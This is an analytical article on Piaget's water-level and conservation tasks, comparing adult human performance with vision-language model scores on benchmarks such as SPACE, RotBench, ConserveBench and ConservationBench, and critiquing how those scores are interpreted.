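Some psychologists in Piaget's tradition attribute the error to limits on mental effort. To draw the line correctly, a person has to ignore the strong lines of the container's walls, judge the horizontal from something further away, and keep it in mind while drawing. When that takes too much effort, the person follows the nearest line instead. The account fits how difficulty varies between items. In Abadi's online test, 65 percent of students were right about a beer bottle lying on its side and 34 percent about the same bottle turned by 135 degrees. Vasta, Belongia and Ribble (1994), in *Investigating the Orientation Effect on the Water-Level Task*, followed up earlier reports that larger tilts lead to larger errors and found the effect in both men and women.

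Effort is not the only possible explanation for these patterns, though. The frame-of-reference account can explain equally well why round containers are easier than straight-sided ones. Hecht and Proffitt gave people unlimited time, and nearly half still failed. Most people are also quite sure of their answers, right or wrong, which would be surprising if they had found the problem too demanding.

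Some adults may also misread the question. Work by Vasta that Abadi cites found that adults who said they pictured the water in motion tended to draw lines that leaned towards the container's rim. They may have been answering a reasonable question about sloshing water. In Hecht and Proffitt's item, an invisible hand holds the beaker still. Of the 57 people who got it wrong, 53 drew a line that leaned with the beaker and only 4 drew one that leaned the other way, so sloshing water can explain only a few of the errors on that item.

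### Judging water in an augmented-reality bottle

Most of this evidence comes from drawings, films and photographs. Abadi tested whether people who draw the water sloping also find sloping water natural when they can pick up the container. She selected 18 of the students who had drawn the water correctly in at least 13 of 16 online drawings, and 17 who had done so in none or one. Nearly all the low scorers she had identified drew lines roughly parallel to the container's base.

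Each person wore a headset that displayed two virtual cylinders, half full of coloured water, in the real room. They could grab, move and tilt the cylinders, and then chose the one that looked or felt more natural. In most trials the water settled level in one cylinder and at a slope in the other. For tilts up to 45 degrees, the slope was a fixed fraction of the cylinder's tilt. Beyond that, the water gradually returned to level as the cylinder approached its side. With a fraction of 0.3, for example, a cylinder tilted by 40 degrees held water that was 12 degrees off level. The false water could either lag behind, staying too close to the cylinder's base, or turn too far, towards the rim. The table gives the percentage of trials in which people chose the level water, where guessing would give 50.

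| False water in the other cylinder | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel to the base, up to a 45° tilt | 91 | 65 |
| Lagging, fraction 0.7 | 89 | 60 |
| Lagging, fraction 0.5 | 86 | 59 |
| Lagging, fraction 0.3 | 77 | 54 |
| Turned too far, fraction 0.3 | 68 | 46 |
| Turned too far, fraction 0.5 | 74 | 51 |
| Turned too far, fraction 0.7 | 82 | 52 |

Over all these trials the high scorers chose the level water 81 percent of the time and the low scorers 55 percent, so realistic displays were not enough to correct the errors of people who had failed on paper. Surprisingly, the false water that the low scorers rejected most often was water parallel to the base (first row), which is what they had drawn. When the choice was between water that lagged and water that turned too far by the same fraction, the low scorers picked the water that turned too far 61 percent of the time.

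This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these adults firmly but mistakenly believe the water's surface stays parallel to the base of the glass. They seem to have no firm expectation about where water settles, and to use the base as a guide when asked to draw a line. The evidence is modest, since it comes from 17 people and 65 percent is not far from guessing. The task was not easy for the high scorers either. Everyone told Abadi that they had not noticed the difference between the cylinders straight away.

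After the main task, Abadi also tested perception by having participants turn a flat surface inside a fixed virtual container until they thought it was level. Abadi excluded one participant who clearly misread the task and set every surface vertical. The median error was 0.36 degrees with the container upright and 2.86 degrees with it tilted by 20 degrees. Thirteen of the remaining 34 participants had average errors above 9 degrees, and 12 of those 13 were low scorers on the drawings.

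So people who were poor at levelling also tended to be poor at drawing the water, but poor levelling does not explain what people found natural. The 13 tended to set the surface leaning with the container. If that was how level looked to them, they should have preferred the water that lagged, but they preferred the water that turned too far. Once Abadi took the drawing scores into account, the levelling scores no longer predicted anyone's choices.

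### Men, women and mastery at nine

Rebelsky noticed that women failed more often than men, and the difference has since been studied extensively. In October 2026 Dejardin and colleagues combined 267 samples from 1964 to 2025, totaling 38,314 people, and found that men did better by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). The gap was smallest in children and rose to 0.41 in adolescents and 0.57 in adults. It has shrunk by about 0.05 per decade of publication, or about 0.03 after adjusting for participants' age, and has shrunk fastest among adolescents. We can't tell from the gap alone whether women have improved or men have got worse.

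In groups of equal size, a difference this large means that sex accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores, so knowing a person's sex does little to predict their score. Training can also remove the difference. Vasta and colleagues (1996) let people work through problems that ran from easy to hard, without telling them the rule. Abadi reports that the trained women then performed as well as men and were more likely than untrained women to state the rule, but did no better on a similar problem about an object hanging in a tilted van.

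The gap between men and women bears on Piaget's timetable. If all children had learned the rule by about nine, adult men and women would both score near the top, and the gap would shrink with age instead of growing. Dejardin and colleagues conclude that some people may never fully develop the idea. Their evidence comes mostly from students in North America and Europe, but one would expect those students to find the task easiest.

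### What this means for testing

Nearly all of these adults presumably understood conservation of liquid, but they still drew the water's surface tilted. Hecht and Proffitt, and later Tenney and colleagues, asked people about water poured from one glass into another of a different width, but only as a filler question, so their results do not show how the two abilities are related in the same adults.

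An adult who draws a sloping line may not know the rule that still water stays level, may know it but judge the line relative to the glass, or may try to draw a level line and be misled by the tilted walls. Telling these cases apart takes a second task with the same person. Asking for the rule in words identifies people who know it but don't use it, and asking them to set a surface level inside a tilted container identifies those who misjudge what is level. A correct drawing is also ambiguous, since more than a third of the accurate students in Myer and Hensley's study could not state the rule.

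The answer format alone can change the score. A low scorer who draws the water parallel to the base may still reject such water when level water is shown next to it, as Abadi's low scorers did about two times in three. That person would fail a drawing test but could pass a multiple-choice item in which every wrong option showed water parallel to the base. Dejardin and colleagues found that the gap between men and women did not differ reliably across drawing, choosing and adjusting, but this doesn't show that equal numbers of people pass in each format. Wording also matters. McAfee and Proffitt could make most people fail with wording that drew attention to the container. The human score in an AI benchmark therefore depends on who was tested, how they answered and how the question directed their attention.

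## The water-level test in the SPACE benchmark

Researchers at Apple included the water-level test in SPACE, a benchmark for AI models with 15 spatial tests adapted from research on people and animals. In their paper, *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, they answered the title question "Not yet." In five of the tests, a model must learn a layout from a video and then estimate directions and distances, choose the right map, retrace a route or find a shortcut. The other ten, including the water-level test, use small pictures and puzzles.

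### Fifty questions and their wrong options

Each question uses six pictures: the filled container, the same container rotated and empty, and the four answer options. The prompt includes an instruction to think step by step before answering but, unlike Hecht and Proffitt's wording, does not specify that the container is at rest.

The test has 50 questions and 300 pictures, so no two questions share a picture. The researchers cropped the extra white space around each drawing. If the drawings show only the container, then only the edge of the picture can stand in for the ground.

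Every model answered each question four times, with the correct picture in a different position each time, for a total of 200 answers. A model that always replied "2" would therefore score exactly 25 percent, the chance level. The human score comes from 29 people aged 20 to 50, who divided the questions of the whole benchmark among themselves and worked without pen and paper. They got 94.0 percent on the water-level test, which is 47 out of 50 if each question went to only one person.

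The paper does not specify how the wrong options were made. It describes the choices only as pictures of the tilted container "with varying water levels", which could mean lines at different angles, different amounts of water, or both. The table gives the expected scores for two of the wrong rules in each case, assuming the model sees the pictures clearly and guesses when its rule does not determine the answer.

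| How the four pictures differ | Page-horizontal rule | Container-parallel rule |
|---|---|---|
| Angle only, with one line parallel to the base | 100% | 0% |
| Amount only, with every line level | 25% | 25% |
| Both, with two level lines and one parallel to the base | 50% | 0% |

The question would test horizontality if the answer options differed only in the water's angle, and conservation if they differed only in its amount. The name "water-level test" covers both, and a reader can't distinguish them from the score alone.

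The human score is weak evidence of how tempting the wrong options were. About 40 percent of adults fail when they have to draw the waterline, so three errors in 50 suggest either that few of the wrong options were tempting or that people recognise level water more easily than they draw it. The data are public, so anyone could settle the question by sorting the 200 answer pictures by water angle and amount.

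### The 2024 scores

The Apple team tested six vision-language models, and their makers have since replaced all six with much stronger ones. In the table, the second column shows each model's average over the four runs, and the third shows the standard deviation between runs. The last column shows the model's average over all ten small-scale tests.

| Model | Water-level test (%) | Spread between runs | Average of ten tests (%) |
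|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | ±10.8 | 40.1 |
| Pixtral 12B | 43.0 | ±7.0 | 25.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.0 | ±4.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4v | 35.0 | ±7.7 | 30.8 |
| Llava interleave 7B | 25.0 | ±8.5 | 20.9 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 22.5 | ±7.9 | 22.0 |
| *People* | *94.0* | | |
| *Chance* | *25.0* | | *23.4* |

GPT-4o clearly did better than guessing, but its four runs differed a lot. Each run used the same 50 questions, with only the order of the options changed, so a model that reliably recognised the right picture would have scored the same each time. With a standard deviation of 10.8, GPT-4o's best and worst runs must have been at least 20 points apart, or 10 questions out of 50. Many of its answers therefore changed when the options were reordered or when the model was asked again.

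Luck is harder to rule out for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4v. If all 200 answers were independent, a guesser's score would have a standard error of about 3 points, and 37 percent would be far above chance. If a guesser chose the same picture each time, there would be only 50 independent answers, the standard error would be about 6 points, and 37 percent would be at the edge of what luck can produce. The true standard error is somewhere in between. Both models scored about as well as a model that rules out one picture and guesses among the other three, which would get 33 percent. A model that rules out two would get 50 percent, a little less than GPT-4o.

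The wide spread between models does show that the test is not meaningless to all of them, since a test that no model could make sense of would leave every score near 25. It doesn't show which models are good at spatial tasks in general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average over the ten tests but came third on this one, behind Pixtral, a small open model whose overall average was close to chance. (Pixtral's average counts two tests on which it ran out of memory as zeros.)

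GPT-4o's score of 59 percent also doesn't show that it knew water stays level. On another test in the benchmark, where a model has to find a pair of lines that meet at the same angle as a given pair, GPT-4o scored 26.5 percent, which is about chance, while people scored 82.0 percent. It might have known the rule about water but compared angles so poorly that it chose a line some way off, or it might have had no idea about water and chosen the picture that looked most ordinary.

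### Where newer models stand

There appears to be no published score on this water-level test for any model released in 2025 or 2026. Several later evaluations test related spatial abilities but do not include it. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) ranked GPT-5 first on average over eight spatial benchmarks, not including SPACE, though still far behind people in core areas. In *Defining and Evaluating Visual Language Models' Basic Spatial Abilities*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) define spatial perception as the ability to perceive horizontal and vertical without interference from other information. This could describe the water-level task, but they measure the ability with a test about buildings made of cubes.

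*SpatiaLab* includes questions on the effects of gravity, which were among its harder ones. In a tally of five models' answers, 9 of the 25 gravity questions got no correct answers, and only one was answered correctly by all five models. The paper attributes the errors to unstable encoding of orientation and physics and to a reliance on surface correlations, which would mean the models failed at both seeing and reasoning.

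The best models of late 2026 probably score above 59 percent on SPACE's drawings, since models have improved quickly on many spatial tests. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) repeated a task from SpatialViz, another spatial benchmark, and GPT-5.2 scored 50.0 percent. The best model in the original study had scored 36.25 percent, and people scored about 79. But the improvement has been uneven, as two current benchmarks show.

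Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives a model about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and asks for a floor plan, for each of 50 apartments. A random plan would score 0 and a perfect one 1. On the leaderboard in late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human score, although people had done only 12 of the apartments. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497, and GPT-5.5, one of the top three models when the benchmark came out in May, scored 0.362.

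This is impressive, but it has little bearing on the water-level task, which tests whether a model can keep track of direction relative to something fixed. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect to which, and Andon Labs compares the plans in every rotation and mirror image, so a plan drawn sideways gets the same score as one drawn the right way round. A model can therefore match people here without that ability.

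The second benchmark, *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), does require this. It shows four views of a room, one of which comes from an altered copy of the room, and the task is to pick the view that doesn't fit. Across 1,000 questions, people were right 83.3 percent of the time. The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, was right 39.7 percent of the time, or 34.9 percent if its explanation also had to cite valid evidence. The other five models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

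Astra Pro's result depended heavily on the kind of alteration. When two objects had swapped places, it found the odd view in 92.1 percent of cases, nearly as often as people. When an object had turned by 30 to 90 degrees, it found the odd view in 7.2 percent of cases, compared with 76.0 percent for people. A score so far below chance means that something in the other views misled it. Cao and colleagues had deliberately included unaltered views that looked different because of the camera's position, and models had tended to choose these in earlier trials.

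The model has to judge an object's direction relative to the room while the camera moves, much as a person doing the water-level task judges the water relative to the ground while the bottle moves. The comparison is loose because a room photographed from four angles is much more complicated than a drawing of a bottle, and gravity plays no part in the answer. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that strong models can always judge an object's direction, even when they recognise the object.

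### Whether models see the tilt

The Apple team checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4v could understand the water-level pictures themselves. They asked the models whether the container held water, whether it had turned left, right or not at all from one picture to the next, and by how many degrees.

| Question | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4v (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is there water? | 100 | 100 |
| Which way did the container turn? | 73.9 | 56.3 |
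| By how many degrees? | 38.7 | 32.4 |

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* concludes that the models understood their inputs and that their failures were most likely due to a lack of spatial cognition, because they did much better on this and similar checks than on the tests themselves. The difference was large for some tests but small for this one, where GPT-4o averaged 64.0 percent on the three questions about the pictures and 59.0 percent on the water-level test. The paper itself lists the rotation of water containers among the things that models read poorly.

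Misreading the direction of the tilt doesn't explain all of the errors, however. Even if GPT-4o also read the direction correctly on 73.9 percent of the 50 test items, and all of its correct water lines were on those items, it would still have chosen the wrong picture on a fifth of them. The real share is probably larger, because some of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses on items whose direction it misread.

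A model can also pick out a level line without knowing the tilt, unless it works out the line's angle relative to the container. Such a model would reason that a bottle tipped 30 degrees to the right needs a line turned 30 degrees to the left. If it mistakes right for left, it will turn the line the wrong way even though its reasoning about water is correct.

Models do make this sort of mistake about direction. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) took 350 photographs whose upright orientation is easy for people to recognise, rotated each by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and asked models to identify the rotation. Three people averaged more than 97 percent accuracy on a subset of 50 photographs. All the main models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised upright photographs, and most of the commercial ones usually recognised upside-down ones. None of the models could reliably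 tell 90 degrees from 270.

GPT-4o, for example, was right on 99 percent of upright photographs, 93 percent of upside-down ones, 69 percent of those turned by 90 degrees and 19 percent of those turned by 270. A model that could detect that a photograph was on its side, but not distinguish which side, would average 50 percent on the last two groups. GPT-4o averaged 44 percent. It seems to detect that these photographs are turned but guess the direction, favoring one answer.

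Extra help did little to fix this. Niu and colleagues gave models captions, depth maps and outlines of the objects, with small and inconsistent effects. Showing a photograph in all four rotations at once helped the two reasoning models they tested this way but made most of the others worse. Training a model on more examples taught it to recognise upside-down photographs, but whenever its accuracy on one of the two sideways rotations rose, its accuracy on the other fell.

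RotBench rotates whole photographs, while the SPACE test tilts a container inside an upright picture, so they measure slightly different things. Also, the mix-up would affect the water line only at oblique tilts.

### Steady errors on an eye chart

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, used a cleaner test of direction, an eye chart for people who can't read letters. Each capital E on the chart points right, left, up or down, and the patient reports which. The Es differ only in size and direction. Wasif and colleagues uploaded six of these charts, each with 61 Es, and one ordinary letter chart to the consumer chat versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and collected more than 50,000 judgments.

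GPT in its fast mode scored highest, at 97.0 percent, and Gemini in its fast mode scored lowest, at 43.0 percent. Longer reasoning raised Grok's score from 64.1 to 96.6 percent and Gemini's from 43.0 to 64.4 percent, hardly changed Claude's, and slightly lowered GPT's.

The errors were systematic. In fast mode, Claude identified almost every E correctly on charts where they all pointed left or all pointed down, but got none right on the chart where they all pointed up. It mostly labeled those Es "down". When Gemini was wrong, it usually said the E pointed to the right. On charts where every E pointed the same way, Gemini in fast mode gave them all the same label in 96 percent of trials, but the label was usually wrong.

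When a child makes the same error consistently, psychologists have good reason to infer a belief, such as the belief that water stays parallel to the base of the bottle. It is harder to infer a rule from a model's consistent error, which may only mean that the model misreads one direction the same way every time. If a model chose the line sloping the wrong way for every right-leaning bottle and the correct line for every left-leaning one, misperception would be a more likely explanation than a mistaken belief about water.

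Wasif and colleagues also added a rule to the prompt explaining how to work out the direction from the spine of the E. The rule raised fast Grok's accuracy by 24.9 points, made no real difference to GPT, and lowered Claude's and Gemini's by 8 to 13 points. But in an earlier test that sent the same charts to Claude through the API instead of the chat app, Claude scored 98.6 percent with the rule and 50.1 percent without it. A correct rule can therefore help or hurt, depending on the model and even on how the model is accessed.

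### Failing to see and lacking the rule

In a perceptual failure, the model misreads facts about the picture, such as which way the bottle leans or whether a line is level. In a conceptual failure, the model has these facts but applies the wrong rule to them, or no rule. Either failure leads the model to choose the same wrong picture on a multiple-choice test.

If a model's problem is perceptual, it should make fewer errors when the picture is larger or clearer, or is described in words. If the problem is conceptual, a description won't help, and the model should make the same kind of error on every bottle, including those whose tilt it has just reported correctly. One way to test this is to ask a model about both the tilt and the water on each item, and count how often it gets the water wrong after getting the tilt right. The Apple team asked both kinds of question but reported only separate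 averages.

As a control, each of the other nine small-scale tests in SPACE also has a text version, usually a grid of characters, that a model can do without seeing an image. GPT-4o's average rose from 40.1 percent with pictures to 65.2 percent with text, partly because some of the text versions were easier. The water-level test is the only one in the benchmark without a text version, because the SPACE team found no natural way to write it as a grid. One could still describe it in coordinates by listing the corners of the bottle and the two ends of each candidate line.

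*Sophon* (2026) took a similar approach with simple geometric scenes that contained no familiar objects or textures. Open models that had scored 85 to 94 percent on existing spatial benchmarks fell to chance on these scenes. Their accuracy rose by 40 percentage points when they were given the points as coordinates instead, which suggests they could reason about the scenes but couldn't see them.

Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states could recover the spatial facts with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, both in the part that processes the image and in the part that produces language. The models had this information but did not use it to answer. They narrowed the options down to the right kind of answer, then chose among those at random. A small amount of further training brought models of about 7 billion parameters up to the overall accuracy of the best commercial ones, which suggests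 that the models already had the ability but had not connected it to their answers.

So a model can also fail in a third way, when it takes in the picture and can do the reasoning but doesn't combine the two. Grok's jump on the eye charts may be an example, since the charts were the same in both modes and only the reasoning time changed. *Sophon* tested neither water nor tilted containers, and nobody has examined a model's internals this way during the water-level task. For GPT-4o in 2024, the evidence fits a mixture of the three. It often misread which way the container had turned, it chose wrongly on some items where it had probably read the turn correctly, and its answers changed when the options changed position.

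## GPT-4o on Piaget's conservation tasks

GPT-4o's results on Piaget's conservation tasks were stranger than its results on the tilted bottle. It was almost always right when the pictures showed someone moving or pouring things, and mostly wrong when a single picture showed only the result. From this, Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2024) drew the conclusion stated in their title, *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less*. The scores are now out of date, but the reasoning behind that conclusion is worth checking because it can go wrong in the same way with any model.

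### Three pictures or one

Luo and colleagues used ConserveBench, a set of 365 items covering the four standard kinds of conservation task: number, length, solid quantity and liquid volume. In 39 of the items, three pictures in sequence replace the live demonstration a child would watch. In a number item, for example, the first picture shows two rows lined up, the second shows the experimenter's fingers moving one row, and the third shows that row more spread out.

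Luo and colleagues told the model in the prompt that the pictures show one continuous process. They thought this was necessary because a model might otherwise compare the amounts in separate pictures without accounting for what had happened between them.

The remaining 326 items use one picture each, in the same form as the last picture of a number or length item. They ask which row has more objects, which line is longer, or whether the two are the same. The rows hold 3 to 13 coins, circles or trapezoids, some photographed and some drawn by computer. Dough and liquid have no single-picture version because by the end there is nothing left to compare. For example, the glass that the liquid came from is empty.

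GPT-4o answered 38 of the 39 three-picture items correctly (97.44 percent), but scored 31.22 percent on the single pictures. On the 95 single pictures about number, it got 21 right (22.11 percent), while random guessing among the three possible answers (one row, the other row, or the same) would get about 32 right on average.

### The law without the concept

In Piaget's account, a child who conserves number has a concept of number and can mentally undo a change, for example by imagining the coins pushed back together. Such a child should also be able to look at two rows and say whether they are equal. GPT-4o passed the supposedly harder conservation test but failed at comparing the rows. Luo and colleagues concluded that a model can have the law of conservation without the understanding of quantity that the law seems to require.

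Luo and colleagues also suggested a mechanism based on brain-imaging studies of children. Children who succeed at number conservation use brain networks linked to reversing an action in the mind, and others that suppress the habit of judging number by length. They proposed that the pictures of a hand moving the objects may have led the models to infer that the change was reversible and to suppress a misleading strategy. The scores can be explained more simply by a model that answers "the same" whenever it sees objects being moved. Such a model never compares the rows, so it has no misleading strategy to suppress.

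ConserveBench was part of a collection of 2,519 questions on 12 abilities. In *CogDevelop2K*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) drew a harsher conclusion from the same results. They argued that if an agent truly understood that rearranging coins doesn't change their number, it could not count them correctly after watching the rearrangement but incorrectly without watching it. To them, this contradiction shows that the models do not understand their own answers.

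This argument is too strong, because understanding conservation makes counting unnecessary. Someone who has lost their glasses can watch a friend spread out one of two equal rows of coins and know that the rows are still equal, but misjudge a photograph of two rows they never saw laid out. That person understands number but has trouble seeing. GPT-4o may have been in a similar position, since the tested models miscounted most rows of more than three objects.

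One of the examples from Luo and colleagues does favour their reading. The models easily counted three computer-drawn circles in each row but still had trouble choosing the right answer. Poor visual perception can't explain that. Either the models did not connect "three and three" with "the same number", or they had the count but did not use it, as happened with the open models on the geometric scenes in *Sophon*. However, this is only one kind of item, and the simplest in the set.

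### Thirty-nine items with one right answer

The amount stays the same in all 39 three-picture items, as it did in Lozada and Carro's seven tasks. A model that always replied "the same" would therefore score 100 percent, slightly more than GPT-4o did. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, added items in which the amount changes.

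However, GPT-4o's tendency to answer "the same" depended on the three pictures or on the prompt that came with them. The rows in the single pictures about number are also equal, so a model that always answered "the same" would have got all 95 right, but GPT-4o got 21.

GPT-4o's score of 97.44 percent on the three-picture items has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have understood that moving coins does not add or remove any, or it may have recognised a famous experiment. Textbooks and websites often describe Piaget's rows of coins and his tall and short glasses, nearly always explaining that the amount has not changed, and GPT-4o's training text will have included many of these descriptions. Both explanations are also compatible with poor scores on the single pictures, where nothing moves. They predict different answers only when the hand in the middle picture hides a coin in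 its palm. ConserveBench has no such item, so the score gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

The sample is also small, with 39 items, or about ten for each of the four quantities if divided evenly. Luo and colleagues worked with 60 models, but some accept only one picture at a time, so those models could not have processed the three-picture items.

Luo and colleagues print one wrong answer on liquid, which may well be GPT-4o's only error. The model said that the water in the short glass was not the same as the water that had been in the tall one, then explained that pouring does not change the quantity, apart from "potential spillage or absorption". Luo and colleagues read this as a sign of reasoning more advanced than a young child's. A few drops do stay behind in the glass, but the model gave its explanation after its answer, so the explanation is weak evidence of how it reached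 the answer. In a case from the team's later work, described below, GPT-4o gave an equally sensible explanation of something that was not in the picture.

### The denser row

Children who fail the number task say that the longer row has more. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake. In all 74 of its wrong answers to the single-picture number questions, it chose the shorter, more tightly packed row. Random choice between the two wrong answers would have split them about evenly, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Luo and colleagues call the pattern a "dense-equals-more" strategy and say they do not know where it comes from.

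According to research that Luo and colleagues cite, older children and adults are still inclined to pick the longer row but can resist with a little effort. GPT-4o seems not to have had this bias at all. A five-year-old and GPT-4o could therefore both answer wrongly about the same two rows but choose different ones.

It is less clear that GPT-4o was judging by density. When two rows have the same number of objects, the denser row is also the shorter one. Seven coins span 18 cm when placed 3 cm apart, but 12 cm when placed 2 cm apart. A model that picks the shorter row therefore gives the same answers as one that picks the denser row. A test with a row of seven coins and a row of five, both spaced 2 cm apart, could distinguish the two. A model judging by density would favour neither row, while one that prefers shorter rows would pick the five coins.

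Position could matter too. If the spread-out row was usually at the bottom, a model that tended to answer "the upper row" would appear to prefer dense rows, and the paper does not describe swapping the rows to rule this out. Miscounting is perhaps the most likely explanation. If GPT-4o tended to count one coin too many in a tight row, or one too few in a loose row, it would report that the tight row had more because of a consistent counting error, not a strategy based on density.

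*NumerosityVLM* (2026), a benchmark for how vision-language models judge number, notes that object size, density and the extent of the area that the objects cover all affect human judgements of number. It tests models with three kinds of object at 12 numbers under six controlled conditions. Finding the cause of GPT-4o's error would take a test more like this than a set of equal rows.

### CoreCognition and the altered bridge

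In 2025 the team published CoreCognition, a reworked and renamed version of the benchmark, with 1,503 questions on the same 12 abilities. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 230 models with 11 prompts. Like the SPACE team, they repeated each multiple-choice question with the options in a different order.

On CoreCognition's conservation questions, GPT-4o scored 69.97 percent, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 78.38 and people scored 88.89. GPT-4o's result lies between its two ConserveBench scores and is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of questions. At its ConserveBench rates, GPT-4o would also score 70 percent on a test with 59 percent three-picture items and 41 percent single-picture items. CoreCognition uses different questions, so this only illustrates how a respectable average can combine one very good score and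 one very bad one.

Models' conservation scores had little relation to their scores on most of the other abilities, whereas Piaget treated conservation as a sign that a child's thinking as a whole had reached a new stage. Larger models did better than smaller ones at the most advanced abilities, such as using tools and understanding intentions, but size made significantly less difference to conservation. Reasoning models did not reliably outperform their ordinary counterparts on conservation, although o1 did better than GPT-4o.

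Li and colleagues developed a method called Concept Hacking to separate knowledge from shortcuts. They took 45 questions from the benchmark and changed only the feature of each picture that decides the answer, leaving the wording the same, so that the right answer became the opposite. One original picture shows a bridge running out over the sea that seems to narrow with distance but has the same width throughout. In the altered picture, the bridge really does narrow.

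They sorted models by their results on the original and altered versions. A model that gets both right has the knowledge, and one that gets only the original right is relying on a shortcut. A model that gets the original wrong lacks the knowledge, and if it gets the altered version right, it may hold a false belief, such as that distant things really are thinner.

The method works well for the rows of coins. Suppose the original picture shows two rows with the same number of coins, one of them spread out, and can be altered by adding a coin to either the spread-out row or the tight one. The table gives the result for each way of answering.

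| Way of answering | Equal rows | Extra coin in the spread-out row | Extra coin in the tight row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting correctly | right | right | right |
| Always "the same" | right | wrong | wrong |
| Longer row has more | wrong | right | wrong |
| Denser row has more | wrong | wrong | right |

No two rows of the table match, but items with equal rows of coins can't distinguish correct counting from always answering "the same". It also matters which row gets the extra coins. The typical young child would get every altered item right if coins were added only to the spread-out row, and so would a respondent with GPT-4o's pattern if they were added only to the tight row.

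Most of the models in the study did better than chance on both versions but much worse than people. Of the rest, a sizeable group did well on the altered pictures and worse than chance on the originals, which is the pattern a false belief would produce. A smaller group did the reverse, which is the pattern a shortcut would produce. Larger models were no closer to human performance and showed more of both kinds of failure.

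GPT-4o's errors on the altered pictures came mainly from shortcuts. When it saw the bridge that really narrowed, it explained that "the converging lines of the bridge create an illusion of decreasing width". This describes perspective correctly and would have been a good answer to the original question. One would expect this kind of mistake if GPT-4o had also answered the three-picture conservation items by recognising the experiment and giving the textbook explanation, without checking whether it fit the scene.

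The bridge question does not test conservation, however, and 45 pairs spread evenly over 12 abilities would leave about four for each. Li and colleagues say that the pairs take too much careful work to make in large numbers, and that models probably still use shortcuts elsewhere in CoreCognition, which would inflate their scores. Four pairs would be far too few to establish whether GPT-4o's 38 right answers out of 39 came from knowledge or habit.

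## 112 models on matched conservation videos

ConservationBench, a later benchmark by several of the researchers who tested GPT-4o, has 192 pairs of videos. One video in each pair shows an action that leaves an amount the same, such as spreading out a row of coins. In the other, a matched control, the amount changes. The team tested 112 vision-language models and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*.

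The results support a weaker claim than the title makes. Most models scored no higher than a model could while ignoring the pictures. The best ones responded to real changes in the amount but still missed about half of them or more.

### The videos and the questions

The benchmark covers four quantities, with 48 pairs of videos for each. In the videos, someone rearranges one of two rows of three to eight coins (number), slides or turns one of two straws (length), pours liquid between a tall glass and a short one (volume), or reshapes a piece of playdough (size). In Smith's *Interview with William Yijiang Li* (2026), Yijiang Li, one of the two lead authors, says that in the controls the person adds or removes coins, changes the length of the straw, leaves some liquid in the first glass, or leaves out some of the playdough. The team also varied irrelevant details, such as the colour of the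 liquid and the spacing of the coins, so that memorising one scene would not help.

The models received 3, 5, 7, 9 or 16 still frames from each video, always including the first and the last. The team picked the frames in between at even intervals, used the choices of 18 people, or used software that selects frames relevant to the question. They also wrote four prompts: a direct question, one that presented the frames as a sequence, one that described a continuous process, and one with an instruction to reason step by step. Five frame counts, three selection methods and four prompts make 60 combinations, or 23,040 questions across 384 videos.

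Each question has three options: the amounts are equal, the first is greater, or the second is greater. The number and length questions ask only about the last frame, so a model can answer them by counting the coins or comparing the straws. The volume and size questions compare an amount in the first frame with an amount in the last. The two glasses differ in shape, so a model can't answer these from the height of the liquid and has to take account of the pouring.

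### Accuracy on the two halves

The models' average accuracy ranged from 20 to 69 percent. People who answered a sample of 864 questions averaged 98.35 percent. The table gives results, in percent, for people and eight of the models. The last column is strict pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answered both videos correctly.

| Model | Amount stays the same | Amount changes | Average | Both right |
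|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 43.9 | 69.1 | 41.2 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 83.0 | 46.4 | 64.7 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 35.8 | 63.7 | 33.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 45.4 | 60.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64.6 | 52.1 | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| InternVL3.5 1B (MPO) | 96.4 | 2.5 | 49.4 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 0.0 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.2 Plus | 0.7 | 51.5 | 26.1 | 0.3 |
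| *People* | *98.6* | *98.2* | *98.4* | *96.7* |

Models that did better on the conservation videos tended to do worse on the controls, with a correlation of −0.51 across the 112 models. One would expect this if models differed mainly in how readily they answer "the same", because that answer is right on every conservation video and wrong on every control. InternVL3.5 1B is an extreme case, and it scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the conservation videos.

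The team's finding of a bias towards "the same" holds for most of the models, but about one in six had the opposite bias and did better on the controls. InternVL-Chat 1.2 Plus almost never said that the amounts were equal.

### Chance level for a pair

Strict pairwise accuracy was under 10 percent for 82 of the 112 models. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded 33.3 percent, which the paper uses as the chance level. But that is the chance of guessing one three-option question correctly, and a pair contains two. A model that guesses each answer independently gets both right with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or 11.1 percent.

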